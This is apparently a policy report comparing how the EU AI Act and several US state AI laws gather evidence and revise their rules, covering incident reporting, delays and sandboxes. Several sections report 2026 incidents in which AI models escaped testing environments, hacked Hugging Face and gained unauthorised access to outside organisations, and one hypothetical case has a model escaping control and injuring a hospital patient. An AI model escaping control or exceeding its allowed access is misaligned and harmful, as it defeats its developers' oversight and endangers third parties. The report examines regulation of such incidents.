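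The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists no ban on sexual deepfakes. Lawmakers and governments pushed for one during the negotiations. The final text bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that can easily produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Using an AI system to produce this material is illegal even if the system itself is legal. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

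The agreement to close the gap came before the report that officially identified it. The review may still have had some influence. In the letter that Bertuzzi described in March, the Commission told a member of Parliament, Sergey Lagodinsky, that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. This answered a legal question that mattered to the negotiations, and the review gives the same answer. But lawmakers and governments were already pressing for a ban. The regulation mentions the duty to keep Article 5 under review, but it attributes the change to technological and social developments, above all the widespread use of these systems. Press coverage and public anger would probably have produced a ban without any review clause.

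The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk AI. The rules for uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The Commission's main reasons were that many member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that enforce the Act, and that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Companies would have had to meet the requirements without knowing exactly what they involved. The Commission estimated that the package as proposed could save businesses and public bodies between €297 million and €433 million.

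The Commission first proposed that the rules for Annex III uses apply six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept the deadline but dropped the trigger based on the Commission's confirmation. Companies therefore have a fixed date to plan around, and the rules will not start sooner even if the standards are ready.

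The Omnibus also loosened other rules, including the one on staff knowledge of AI. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Companies must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council explain that a strict duty did not suit every type of company and especially burdened smaller firms. The evidence that led to this looser rule was about the burden on companies, not about how much the training improved safety.

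The Commission gathered a good deal of evidence on implementation. Its first round of consultations on digital rules, in spring 2025, drew 718 responses, a second call for evidence drew 513, and 106 small and medium-sized firms answered a separate survey. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment, which would normally compare several options, arguing that the changes were technical and left no options that could usefully be compared. That argument is hard to accept for the postponement, because a six-month delay, a sixteen-month delay and a start date tied to standards are different options, and the legislature chose differently from the Commission.

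Critics disagree about what the package should have done. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has postponed those demands without fixing them. If she is right, companies will face much the same problem in December 2027. An equally strong objection from the other side is that people whose job applications or benefits depend on these systems must wait another sixteen months for protection. The postponement makes most sense if the standards arrive in the meantime, since later protection with clear rules may be worth more than earlier protection that nobody knows how to apply.

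The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a place for "perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning" and argues that this makes the rules less stable. The Omnibus partly supports this criticism, because the EU changed important dates only weeks before the original ones arrived. But the change came from a separate programme to reduce the burden of EU rules and had little to do with the yearly review, so a company that had planned around the timetable in Article 112 would not have expected it.

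The EU did learn from evidence to some extent. The case for postponement would have been much weaker if standards and national authorities had been ready on time, so different evidence might well have led to a different decision. But the Commission had already committed itself to simplifying EU law and was looking for rules to lighten, so the evidence probably affected which rules it chose more than whether it would loosen any. None of this evidence depended on what developers had disclosed about risk.

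The package also shows that delegated power is not always much faster than legislation. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in just over eight months. The Commission must consult experts before adopting a delegated act, which can then take up to six more months if Parliament or the Council extends the veto period. The Omnibus was much quicker than the original Act, though an approaching deadline probably helped.

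### Less evidence for the next reviews

When the EU postponed the high-risk rules, it also delayed much of the evidence needed for the yearly reviews. Companies cannot report serious incidents involving high-risk systems under the Act until the rules that define those systems apply. For the uses in Annex III, few if any such reports are likely before December 2027. The 2026 and 2027 reviews will probably have to rely on press reports and consultations again.

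The same problem affects regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies test AI products with help from a regulator. The European Commission expects them to reveal gaps in the law and questions of interpretation. The Act originally required each member state to have at least one sandbox running by August 2026. The Omnibus moved that deadline to 2 August 2027 and also allows the AI Office to set up its own sandbox. National authorities must report on a sandbox each year, starting one year after it opens. A country that waits until the deadline will send its first report in August 2028, when the wider evaluation of the high-risk areas is due.

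The postponement may have affected the Commission's power to change the high-risk list. Article 7, which sets out this power, is in a section that the Omnibus postponed to December 2027 for Annex III systems. A literal reading could prevent the Commission from adding a high-risk use before then, even though Article 97 grants the power from August 2024. The legislators may not have intended this result, and a court might read the provisions differently.

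The second yearly assessment is due in 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it as of early December. It does not have to address the year's most discussed AI incidents, because those incidents involve general-purpose models and the yearly review covers only the bans and the high-risk list.

### The escaped agents and the research exemption

Two escapes by AI models in the summer of 2026 have raised the question of whether the Act applies to what a company does with a model inside its own laboratory. One was OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

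The EU's reporting channel worked better in the OpenAI case than California's, where the incident fell below the reporting threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about the incident. It argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but might not require reports of future ones.

The difficulty comes from two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Both exist so that the Act does not burden scientists with rules meant for products.

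A company can argue that a model's escape from a test happens during testing and so falls outside the Act. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that legal experts quoted in October took roughly this view. The second exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an escaped agent does act in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

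The counterargument is that a company may already be putting a model to practical use while calling the work research. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, has argued that the Act can apply as soon as a developer deploys a system internally, or when people in the EU use its output. On this reading, the second exemption covers only work done before then. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argues that models never released to the public may fall under the Act. The question matters for the Hugging Face case because OpenAI's technical report found that an internal research model had "the broadest confirmed role" in the incident. It will matter more as companies use unreleased models to help build new ones.

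The facts could be disputed under either argument. A model that staff use every day for coding looks much more like a deployed product than one used only in an experiment. Regulators would need to know how the company used the model before they could apply either argument, which gives them a reason to ask for information.

A narrower exemption would also have drawbacks. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act may already apply to academics who publish their models and code alongside their papers. Narrowing the exemption for everyone to reach a few large laboratories could make that problem worse. The EU could avoid this by limiting the change to models with systemic risk, which few academics can afford to train.

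So far the Commission has responded by enforcing the existing law. It gained the power to do so on 2 August 2026, when, according to The Next Web, the responsible unit had 36 people. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

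On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. A company that breaks the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

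Neither these incidents nor other reports from developers of general-purpose models appear to have led to a proposal to amend the Act so far. The incidents came too late for the Omnibus, which Parliament and the Council had adopted in June. The Commission promised guidance on the research exemptions in November 2025, but that was eight months before the escapes, and its examples were medicines and medical devices. Guidance could explain how the Commission interprets the exemptions, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what they mean.

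The Commission cannot change the exemptions by delegated act either. They are in Article 2, which defines the Act's scope, and none of the Commission's delegated powers extends to them. Changing them would require new legislation. The Commission may also have a tactical reason to wait. If it proposed amending the Act to cover internal testing, OpenAI and Anthropic could cite the proposal as evidence that the present law does not cover such testing.

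## How do California and New York pass developers' reports on to lawmakers?

California and New York depend more on mandated reports than the EU does. California divides the job of reporting to the legislature among three agencies, while New York gives it to a single office, which can also add reporting duties by rule.

### California's three yearly reports

SB 53 requires three reports a year, starting on 1 January 2027:

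| Agency | Subject | Recipients | Must it recommend changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Technology | The definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" | Legislature | Yes, but only to these definitions |
| Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | Legislature and Governor | No |
| Attorney General | Reports from whistleblowers | Legislature and Governor | No |

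California's Department of Technology must make recommendations, but the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services, which receive the confidential evidence, do not have to share it with the Department or recommend anything themselves. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), either office may send an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate" state agencies, which could include the Department. But the three agencies' yearly reports are due at the same time, so the Department cannot count on reading that year's incident report before it finishes its own.

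A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators just before the final vote. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies as critical, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer and may also review reports from the public. The office's yearly report covers the incidents it has reviewed since the previous yearly report.

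Normally every three months, large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The yearly report does not have to mention these summaries. Legislators may therefore hear nothing about internal use until it causes serious harm, even though an internal research model played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face hack.

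The definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that the first incident report could be almost empty. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition excluded what did happen, or that developers failed to report it.

The Attorney General's report could help legislators tell these explanations apart. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Several whistleblower reports in a year without any incident reports would suggest that developers were leaving something out. However, late amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it doesn't cover the outside specialists whom companies hire to test their models.

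### What the Department of Technology must weigh

The Department must recommend whether and how to update the three definitions so that they reflect current technology, research and accepted standards. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, lists five factors for it to take into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law or guidance. If a federal law or regulation contains a definition, the Department must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.
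2. The views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. How early a developer can tell, before training or releasing a model, whether the law will apply.
4. How complicated it is to work out whether the law covers a developer or a model.
5. Whether people outside the company can verify the answer.

The last three factors concern whether a definition is practical. None of the five directly concerns whether the definition covers the models that cause harm. The Department can consider harm under its general duty to assess recent evidence, but the statute also sets the aim of each definition. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" should cover "well-resourced" companies. A cheap model that is dangerous but not especially advanced does not fit these aims.

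For the same reason, the Department probably can't address one of the business lobby's main complaints. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the law should focus on a model's risk and not on its developer's size, since small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can also build powerful models. The Department can recommend a different revenue threshold, but recommending that the law treat large and small developers alike would go beyond its instructions.

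The California Department of Technology collected views through an online form, which closed on 1 June 2026. It told respondents to leave out confidential information and warned that it might publish their answers under their names. It does not appear to have published any so far. The state's list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no early filing as of August 2026. It gives a due date every January up to 2039 and no end date for the duty.

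The consultation closed before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, so respondents could not have discussed the incident. The Department can still consider it, but without the public comments that the statute treats as a separate factor.

### How the power to change the definitions ended up with the Legislature

The final text of the vetoed *California Senate Bill SB1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the compute threshold by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the original threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have stayed in force until it acted.

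This power was limited because, to be covered, a new model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and the bill adjusted that amount only for inflation. A model that cost $90 million would have remained outside the law however low the agency set the compute figure.

Early drafts of SB 53 moved the power to the Attorney General, but legislators removed that provision. The committee's analysis lists the removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

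Another change on the same list limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, which helps explain why the Hugging Face hack did not qualify. The hack would probably have met SB 1047's broader definition, which included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Legislators therefore narrowed the evidence the state would receive while also giving up the quickest way to correct the law's coverage. Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

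The main argument for letting an agency make the changes itself is speed. SB 1047's first regulation would have been due on the same day as the Department's first recommendations under SB 53, but the recommendations need a bill to take effect and the regulation would not have. A bill can also attract amendments on other subjects, so a legislator who wants only to correct a number may have to reopen a larger debate.

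There are also good arguments for leaving these definitions to legislators. The definitions determine which companies have duties at all, and companies may reasonably expect elected legislators to decide that. The drafts of SB 53 had a particular weakness, because the Attorney General would have decided whom the law covers as well as whom to sue under it. SB 1047 largely avoided this problem by giving the power to a different agency and requiring the board's approval.

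A recommendation can also go further than a regulation. The agency under SB 1047 could change the amount of compute but could not replace compute with another measure. The Department can recommend definitions based on what models can do, which is closer to what the California Report called for.

It might be best for an agency to update the number and the Legislature to decide whether to replace the measure. California's final choice would matter less if legislators reliably took up the recommendations. They pass AI laws often. In 2026 they approved SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. But SB 53 doesn't require the Legislature to hold a hearing on the Department's report, vote on it or reply to it.

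### New York's single office

In September 2025, California's committee compared the two states' bills and counted the Department's recommendations as a form of flexibility that New York's RAISE Act lacked. New York has since overtaken California in this respect. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

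The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office receives incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use, and from 1 January 2028 it must produce a report every year. The report must include:

- anonymous, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed
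- anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models
- recommended updates to the act, if it has any
- other developments that bear on the act's purposes.

The same officials therefore see the confidential evidence and recommend changes. Their recommendations can cover the definition of a critical safety incident and the compute threshold. The officials can also discuss what they learned from the summaries of internal use. The report goes to the Governor and to the legislators most likely to write an amendment: the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior members from both parties on the two technology committees.

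The words "if any" are a weakness, since they let the office send a report without recommendations and without explaining why. New York also has no counterpart to the California Attorney General's report. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out, so its yearly reports will not include a separate count of employees' warnings.

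Unlike any of California's agencies, New York's office may also issue rules to carry out the act and "may consider" additional requirements to report or publish information if they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include information gathered after a critical safety incident and safety frameworks that companies would send directly to the office.

This power might allow the office to require reports of near misses, such as a model that breaks out of a test environment without injuring anyone. Morrison Foerster reads the clause as letting the office impose new reporting duties, which seems the more natural reading, because a power only to think about requirements would be pointless. A company could still object that "may consider" is weaker than "may require", or that legislators deliberately limited incident reports to more serious events. The office would be less open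 to challenge if it left the definition of a critical safety incident alone and created a separate duty to report escapes. It would still need the legislature to amend the law before it could change the compute threshold or limit what developers may release.

Both states allow one other kind of change without a new statute. The agency that receives incident reports can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter. In New York, the office must withdraw this permission if the federal standard no longer qualifies. Developers that use the federal standard must still send the office copies of their federal reports, so the state would continue to receive evidence.

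### Staff and money

New York gives its office a more secure source of income. Large developers must share the full cost of administering the act, and they may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless they pay their share and file a disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years. The New York State Senate's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, presents the dedicated office and its fees as advantages over California's law.

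The fees are unlikely to be a serious burden. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split that equally, each would pay $2 million, or 0.4% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. Because fees fund the office, it could grow without competing with schools and hospitals for money, although developers would have a direct interest in keeping it small.

SB 53 has no comparable fee, so California's three agencies depend on the state budget and must fit the reports around their other work. Neither law sets a minimum number of staff. California does seem to be recruiting some expertise, though. Michael Chen, who worked on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. *Trust but Verify* argues that early choices, such as how to triage incident information, will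 shape the state's approach for years.

### What legislators will see

Developers' reports lose much of their detail before they reach the legislature. Both states require the agencies to anonymize and combine incident information. They also forbid the agencies to include anything in the yearly reports that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. California's Attorney General must also protect whistleblowers' confidentiality.

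Removing a company's name does little harm, because legislators can usually decide whether to widen a definition without knowing who was involved. Combining incidents does more harm. If legislators read only that developers lost control of models three times and that the models caused injuries, they cannot tell whether one company was responsible for all three incidents, whether the causes were the same, or whether existing precautions nearly worked. The right response depends on these facts. A repeated flaw at one company might call for enforcement, while the same flaw at three companies would be a reason to amend the law.

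The cybersecurity limit probably removes the most useful evidence. To understand how a model broke out of a test environment, legislators would need to know which weakness it exploited and why nobody noticed. The same information might help someone attack the company. The agency has good reason to withhold it until the company fixes the weakness, but much less afterward.

Companies are also hard to keep anonymous when there are so few of them. New York must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. If the list has six names, readers may be able to identify a company from the kind of model or the month of the incident. A cautious agency will therefore describe incidents vaguely, and its reports could be less informative than newspaper articles, which can name the company and explain what happened.

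California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may also send legislators complete incident reports, after strongly considering the risks to security and trade secrets. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", but the act does not specify whether these include the legislature.

Private access to the reports would help legislators write a better rule but would make it harder for outsiders to check whether reports lead to changes in the law. A committee that relied on a confidential report might be unable to cite it in public, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the report or a newspaper story had prompted the resulting law. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing a general description of how the reported failure happened and which precautions might have stopped it. Neither law forbids such a description if it stays within the limits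 on confidential information.

### One incident in two states

A hypothetical incident shows how long the process could take. On 1 March 2027, a developer discovers that a frontier model it operates in both California and New York has escaped its control and disrupted a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The event counts as a critical safety incident under both states' laws because a loss of control has caused bodily injury.

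In California, the developer must report the incident by 16 March. If patients are still in immediate danger, it must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the report and includes the incident in its yearly report in January 2028.

A legislator then introduces a bill. Because 2028 is the second year of California's two-year legislative session, both houses must normally pass the bill by 31 August. The Governor has until 30 September to sign it. An ordinary statute takes effect on the first 1 January at least 90 days after its enactment, in this case 1 January 2029. The change therefore takes effect 22 months after the incident, even though everyone met their deadlines.

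SB 53 followed a similar calendar, although 2025 was the first year of a session, when the Legislature sits until September. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records that Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January and the Assembly passed it on 12 September. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect the following January.

The Legislature can act faster by passing an urgency statute, which takes effect as soon as the Governor signs it. This requires a two-thirds vote in each house and a statement of why the matter is urgent. If the Governor signed such a bill on 31 March 2028, the change would take effect 13 months after the incident.

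Sharing the evidence earlier would save even more time. Suppose the Office of Emergency Services sends the incident report directly to legislators in March 2027. That year's deadline for new bills will probably have passed, but legislators could amend a bill already moving through the Legislature. Even an ordinary bill could then take effect on 1 January 2028, a year earlier than under the standard route and without a two-thirds vote.

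New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after it determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. A developer that reaches that point on 1 March 2027 must report by 4 March. The office can then propose a rule without waiting for its yearly report. New York normally gives the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. If the office spends three months analysing the incident, three more drafting a duty to report near misses, and two considering the public's comments, the new duty could begin around 1 January 2028. Emergency rules can start sooner, but they last only 90 days unless the agency renews them.

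| Route | Change takes effect | Months after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| California: yearly report, then an ordinary bill | 1 January 2029 | 22 |
| California: yearly report, then an urgency bill | 31 March 2028 | 13 |
| California: report shared at once, then an ordinary bill | 1 January 2028 | 10 |
| New York: new reporting rule | About 1 January 2028 | 10 |

New York loses its advantage if the change needs a statute. The office would recommend the change in January 2028, and the legislature usually finishes its main business in June. A law that took effect on 1 July 2028 would come 16 months after the incident. But the RAISE Act will take effect about 18 months after legislators first passed it, because the Governor negotiated amendments and the final version gave companies time to prepare. At that pace, a bill passed in June 2028 would not apply until around January 2030, almost three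 years after the incident.

In California, the date of an incident also greatly affects how soon a new law could respond to it, so yearly reporting suits slow trends better than sudden events. If the Office of Emergency Services reviews a mid-December incident in time for the January report, an ordinary bill could take effect a little over a year after the incident. If the developer takes two weeks to report the incident, as the law allows, the office may not cover it until the next report, and the delay grows to just over two years.

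### The faster route California took in 2026

After the Hugging Face hack, California acted without waiting for its yearly reports. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited as background several apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and agents that had defeated their developers' security measures. The Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on 18 November.

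The process had advantages over the yearly reports. Newsom could choose its timing and subject, and four outside experts took part, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The recommendations, as Newsom summarised them, include wider incident reporting, which none of the three yearly reports has to cover.

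Attorney General Rob Bonta also used powers outside SB 53's reporting system. He subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and in November he sued the company. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over far more than the short description in an incident report, and some of the evidence may become public in court. But it examines one company's conduct, usually over several years, to establish liability, so legislators cannot rely on it for a regular picture of the industry.

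An executive order is also an unreliable substitute, because a governor has to decide that the subject deserves attention. Newsom acted after a widely reported hack, with OpenAI itself asking for a stronger law. A gradual rise in less dramatic incidents might not have led to an order, but a yearly count could reveal it if the definition were wide enough to include those incidents.

The first SB 53 reports are due a few days before a new governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office. He has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators will therefore already have a much broader set of proposals to consider when they receive the reports. The Department's advice on definitions could still affect which companies any new duties cover. The incident count may be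 less helpful, because opponents of stricter rules could cite a low number as evidence that the danger is exaggerated. A low count would not support that conclusion, since the definition of an incident excludes the Hugging Face hack.

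## How do other US states and federal bills use expiry dates, delays and trial programmes?

Utah, Colorado and Texas have used deadlines and trials to prompt legislators to revisit their AI laws. Utah gave its law an expiry date, Colorado repeatedly delayed its law's start date, and Texas lets companies test AI under relaxed rules while the state monitors them. These laws mostly concern everyday uses of AI, such as medical advice and hiring, rather than the catastrophic risks that SB 53 and the RAISE Act address. But the deadlines in Utah and Colorado have already forced several decisions, while the first yearly reports from California and New York are still to come.

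### Utah's repeal date

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024, required members of licensed professions, such as nurses and accountants, to tell people when they were dealing with generative AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the act was originally due to expire in May 2025.

Utah legislators renewed the law in March 2025 through *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), which moved the repeal date to 1 July 2027 and provided no money. A second bill narrowed the disclosure duty so that licensed professionals must disclose AI use without being asked only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical or financial advice. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025) treats this narrowing as more important than the extension.

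The expiry date forced legislators to make a decision, and they changed the rule as well as renewing it. But they had little experience to draw on. The law had been in force for less than eleven months, and the new Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which opened in July 2024 according to Government Technology, had existed for about eight months.

The Office runs a "learning laboratory", Utah's version of a regulatory sandbox. It can sign an agreement that temporarily relaxes some rules for a company, which then reports its results to the state. The Utah Department of Commerce describes these agreements as controlled 12-month trials that produce data before the state makes policy. The act also requires the Office to report the laboratory's findings and recommend laws to a legislative committee every year, so the officials who see the evidence also make the recommendations, as in New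 York.

In March 2025 Utah passed HB 452, which regulates chatbots that offer mental health support. The Office may have influenced the bill, since one of the laboratory's early agreements was with ElizaChat, whose mental health app schools can offer to teenagers. No 12-month trial could have finished before the bill passed, so legislators could have learned from the Office's preparatory work and consultations but not from a completed trial.

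The Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025) applies the next deadline, July 2027, to the whole chapter that created the Office and its laboratory. If legislators let the chapter expire, they will also lose their source of evidence about AI. They normally meet from January to early March, so they will probably have to decide in early 2027.

### AI prescriptions on trial

The laboratory's best-known trial is with Doctronic, a health company whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions without involving a doctor in each case. The state announced the agreement in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) signed the 12-month contract under its statutory power to grant "regulatory mitigation agreements", and the state's professional licensing division is also a party.

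According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. After that, the AI can act alone, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the pilot. The Office and the licensing division replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

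A simple calculation shows how much a review of 250 renewals can establish. Suppose physicians find no serious errors among them. If the true error rate were 1.2%, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.988^250 ≈ 0.05

A clean record would be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1.2%. By the same method, 100 clean renewals would suggest only that the rate is below about 3%, and 500 that it is below about 0.6%. A 1.2% limit may be acceptable for drugs where most mistakes do little harm, but it would be far too high for drugs where a mistake can kill.

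The switch to sampling, as Dinsmore describes it, also depends on how many renewals physicians have checked, not on how well the AI has done. The state can presumably stop a trial that goes badly, but basing the switch on the error rate would tie it more directly to the evidence.

The Office negotiates these trials, reports on them and recommends laws based on them, so it has some interest in their success. Its director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that working out which professional boundaries to redraw was his department's "core expertise". That may be true, but the programmes that McCray and colleagues identified as planned adaptation separate the people who assess evidence from those who decide. A sceptical medical board could provide a separate assessment if the state gave it the full data and published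 its findings.

Doctronic's agreement ends around January 2027, so legislators may have its results by the time they consider renewing the act. But any 12-month trial that starts after July 2026 would still be running on the repeal date.

### Texas's sandbox

Texas set up a similar programme in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources can let a company test an AI system for up to 36 months without some of the licences or approvals it would otherwise need. The company must report every quarter on how the system performs, how it is reducing risks, and what consumers and other affected people think of it. The Department reports to the Legislature each year and must recommend changes to the law.

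On paper, this is one of the more complete feedback loops in any state AI law. Its main weakness is timing, because the Texas Legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, from January to about June. Legislators could act on an early report in 2027, but they will normally have to wait until 2029 to act on anything the Department learns after that session.

Sandboxes in both states also give incomplete evidence, because companies volunteer for them. A company applies when an existing rule hinders it, and it will probably bring a product it expects to do well. The results can show that a rule is unnecessary or needs adjusting, but they are less likely to show that a new rule is needed, because a company does not need relief from a rule that does not exist. A legislature that learned only from sandboxes would therefore tend to loosen its laws, even if every trial were honest.

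### Colorado's postponed law

Colorado postponed its AI law and then replaced it before it applied. The original Colorado AI Act covered systems that help decide who gets jobs, housing, health care and other necessities. It required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it required users to assess the systems' effects.

| Date | What happened | What drove it |
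|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signed the act but asked legislators to revise it before it started in February 2026 | Worries about its effects on business |
| Spring 2025 | An attempt to amend it failed | Disagreement among legislators |
| August 2025 | A special session moved the start to 30 June 2026 | The approaching deadline |
| May 2026 | Legislators replaced the act with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027 | A negotiated compromise, under industry and federal pressure |

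To inform these decisions, Colorado legislators created a task force in 2024. It reported in February 2025 that the interested groups agreed on some changes but remained firmly divided on others. Legislators could learn from the report where a compromise might be possible, but not how the act worked in practice. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026), a working group that included lawmakers and officials from the Governor's and Attorney General's offices later tried to resolve the disagreements.

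Accounts of the final rewrite differ on how much evidence and politics mattered. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes it to growing concern about over-regulation and notes that a bipartisan committee's report recommended the changes. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* emphasises industry criticism and a federal legal challenge. Both are probably right, but none of the evidence can have come from experience with the 2024 act, which will now never take effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado scales back AI law with targeted implications for health care* (2026).

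Legislators may reasonably repeal a rule before it applies if they expect it to cost too much. Expected costs are evidence too, and companies should not have to comply with a bad rule just to prove that it is bad. But the state could have used the postponements, which totalled more than a year, to let volunteer companies try out the assessments. The results would have been better evidence than either side's predictions.

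Under Colorado's new act, companies no longer have to carry out impact assessments or run risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The state will therefore have less information about how these systems behave, which makes the next revision harder. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the rewrite removes important safety and testing requirements. The act also makes writing detailed rules mandatory, where it used to be optional. This should make revision easier by letting the state adjust some requirements without another statute.

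A delayed start also creates different incentives from an expiry date. Supporters of Utah's act must win a vote to keep it, whereas opponents of Colorado's law had to win one to stop it from taking effect on schedule. Those opponents didn't have to win the argument about the law's content straight away, because legislators who cannot agree on a new text may still agree on a later date.

### Illinois adds audits

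Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that it resembles the California and New York laws but requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, according to Wilson Sonsini.

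The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of its duties begin only in 2028. Legislators in other states will therefore have to wait some time for the audit results.

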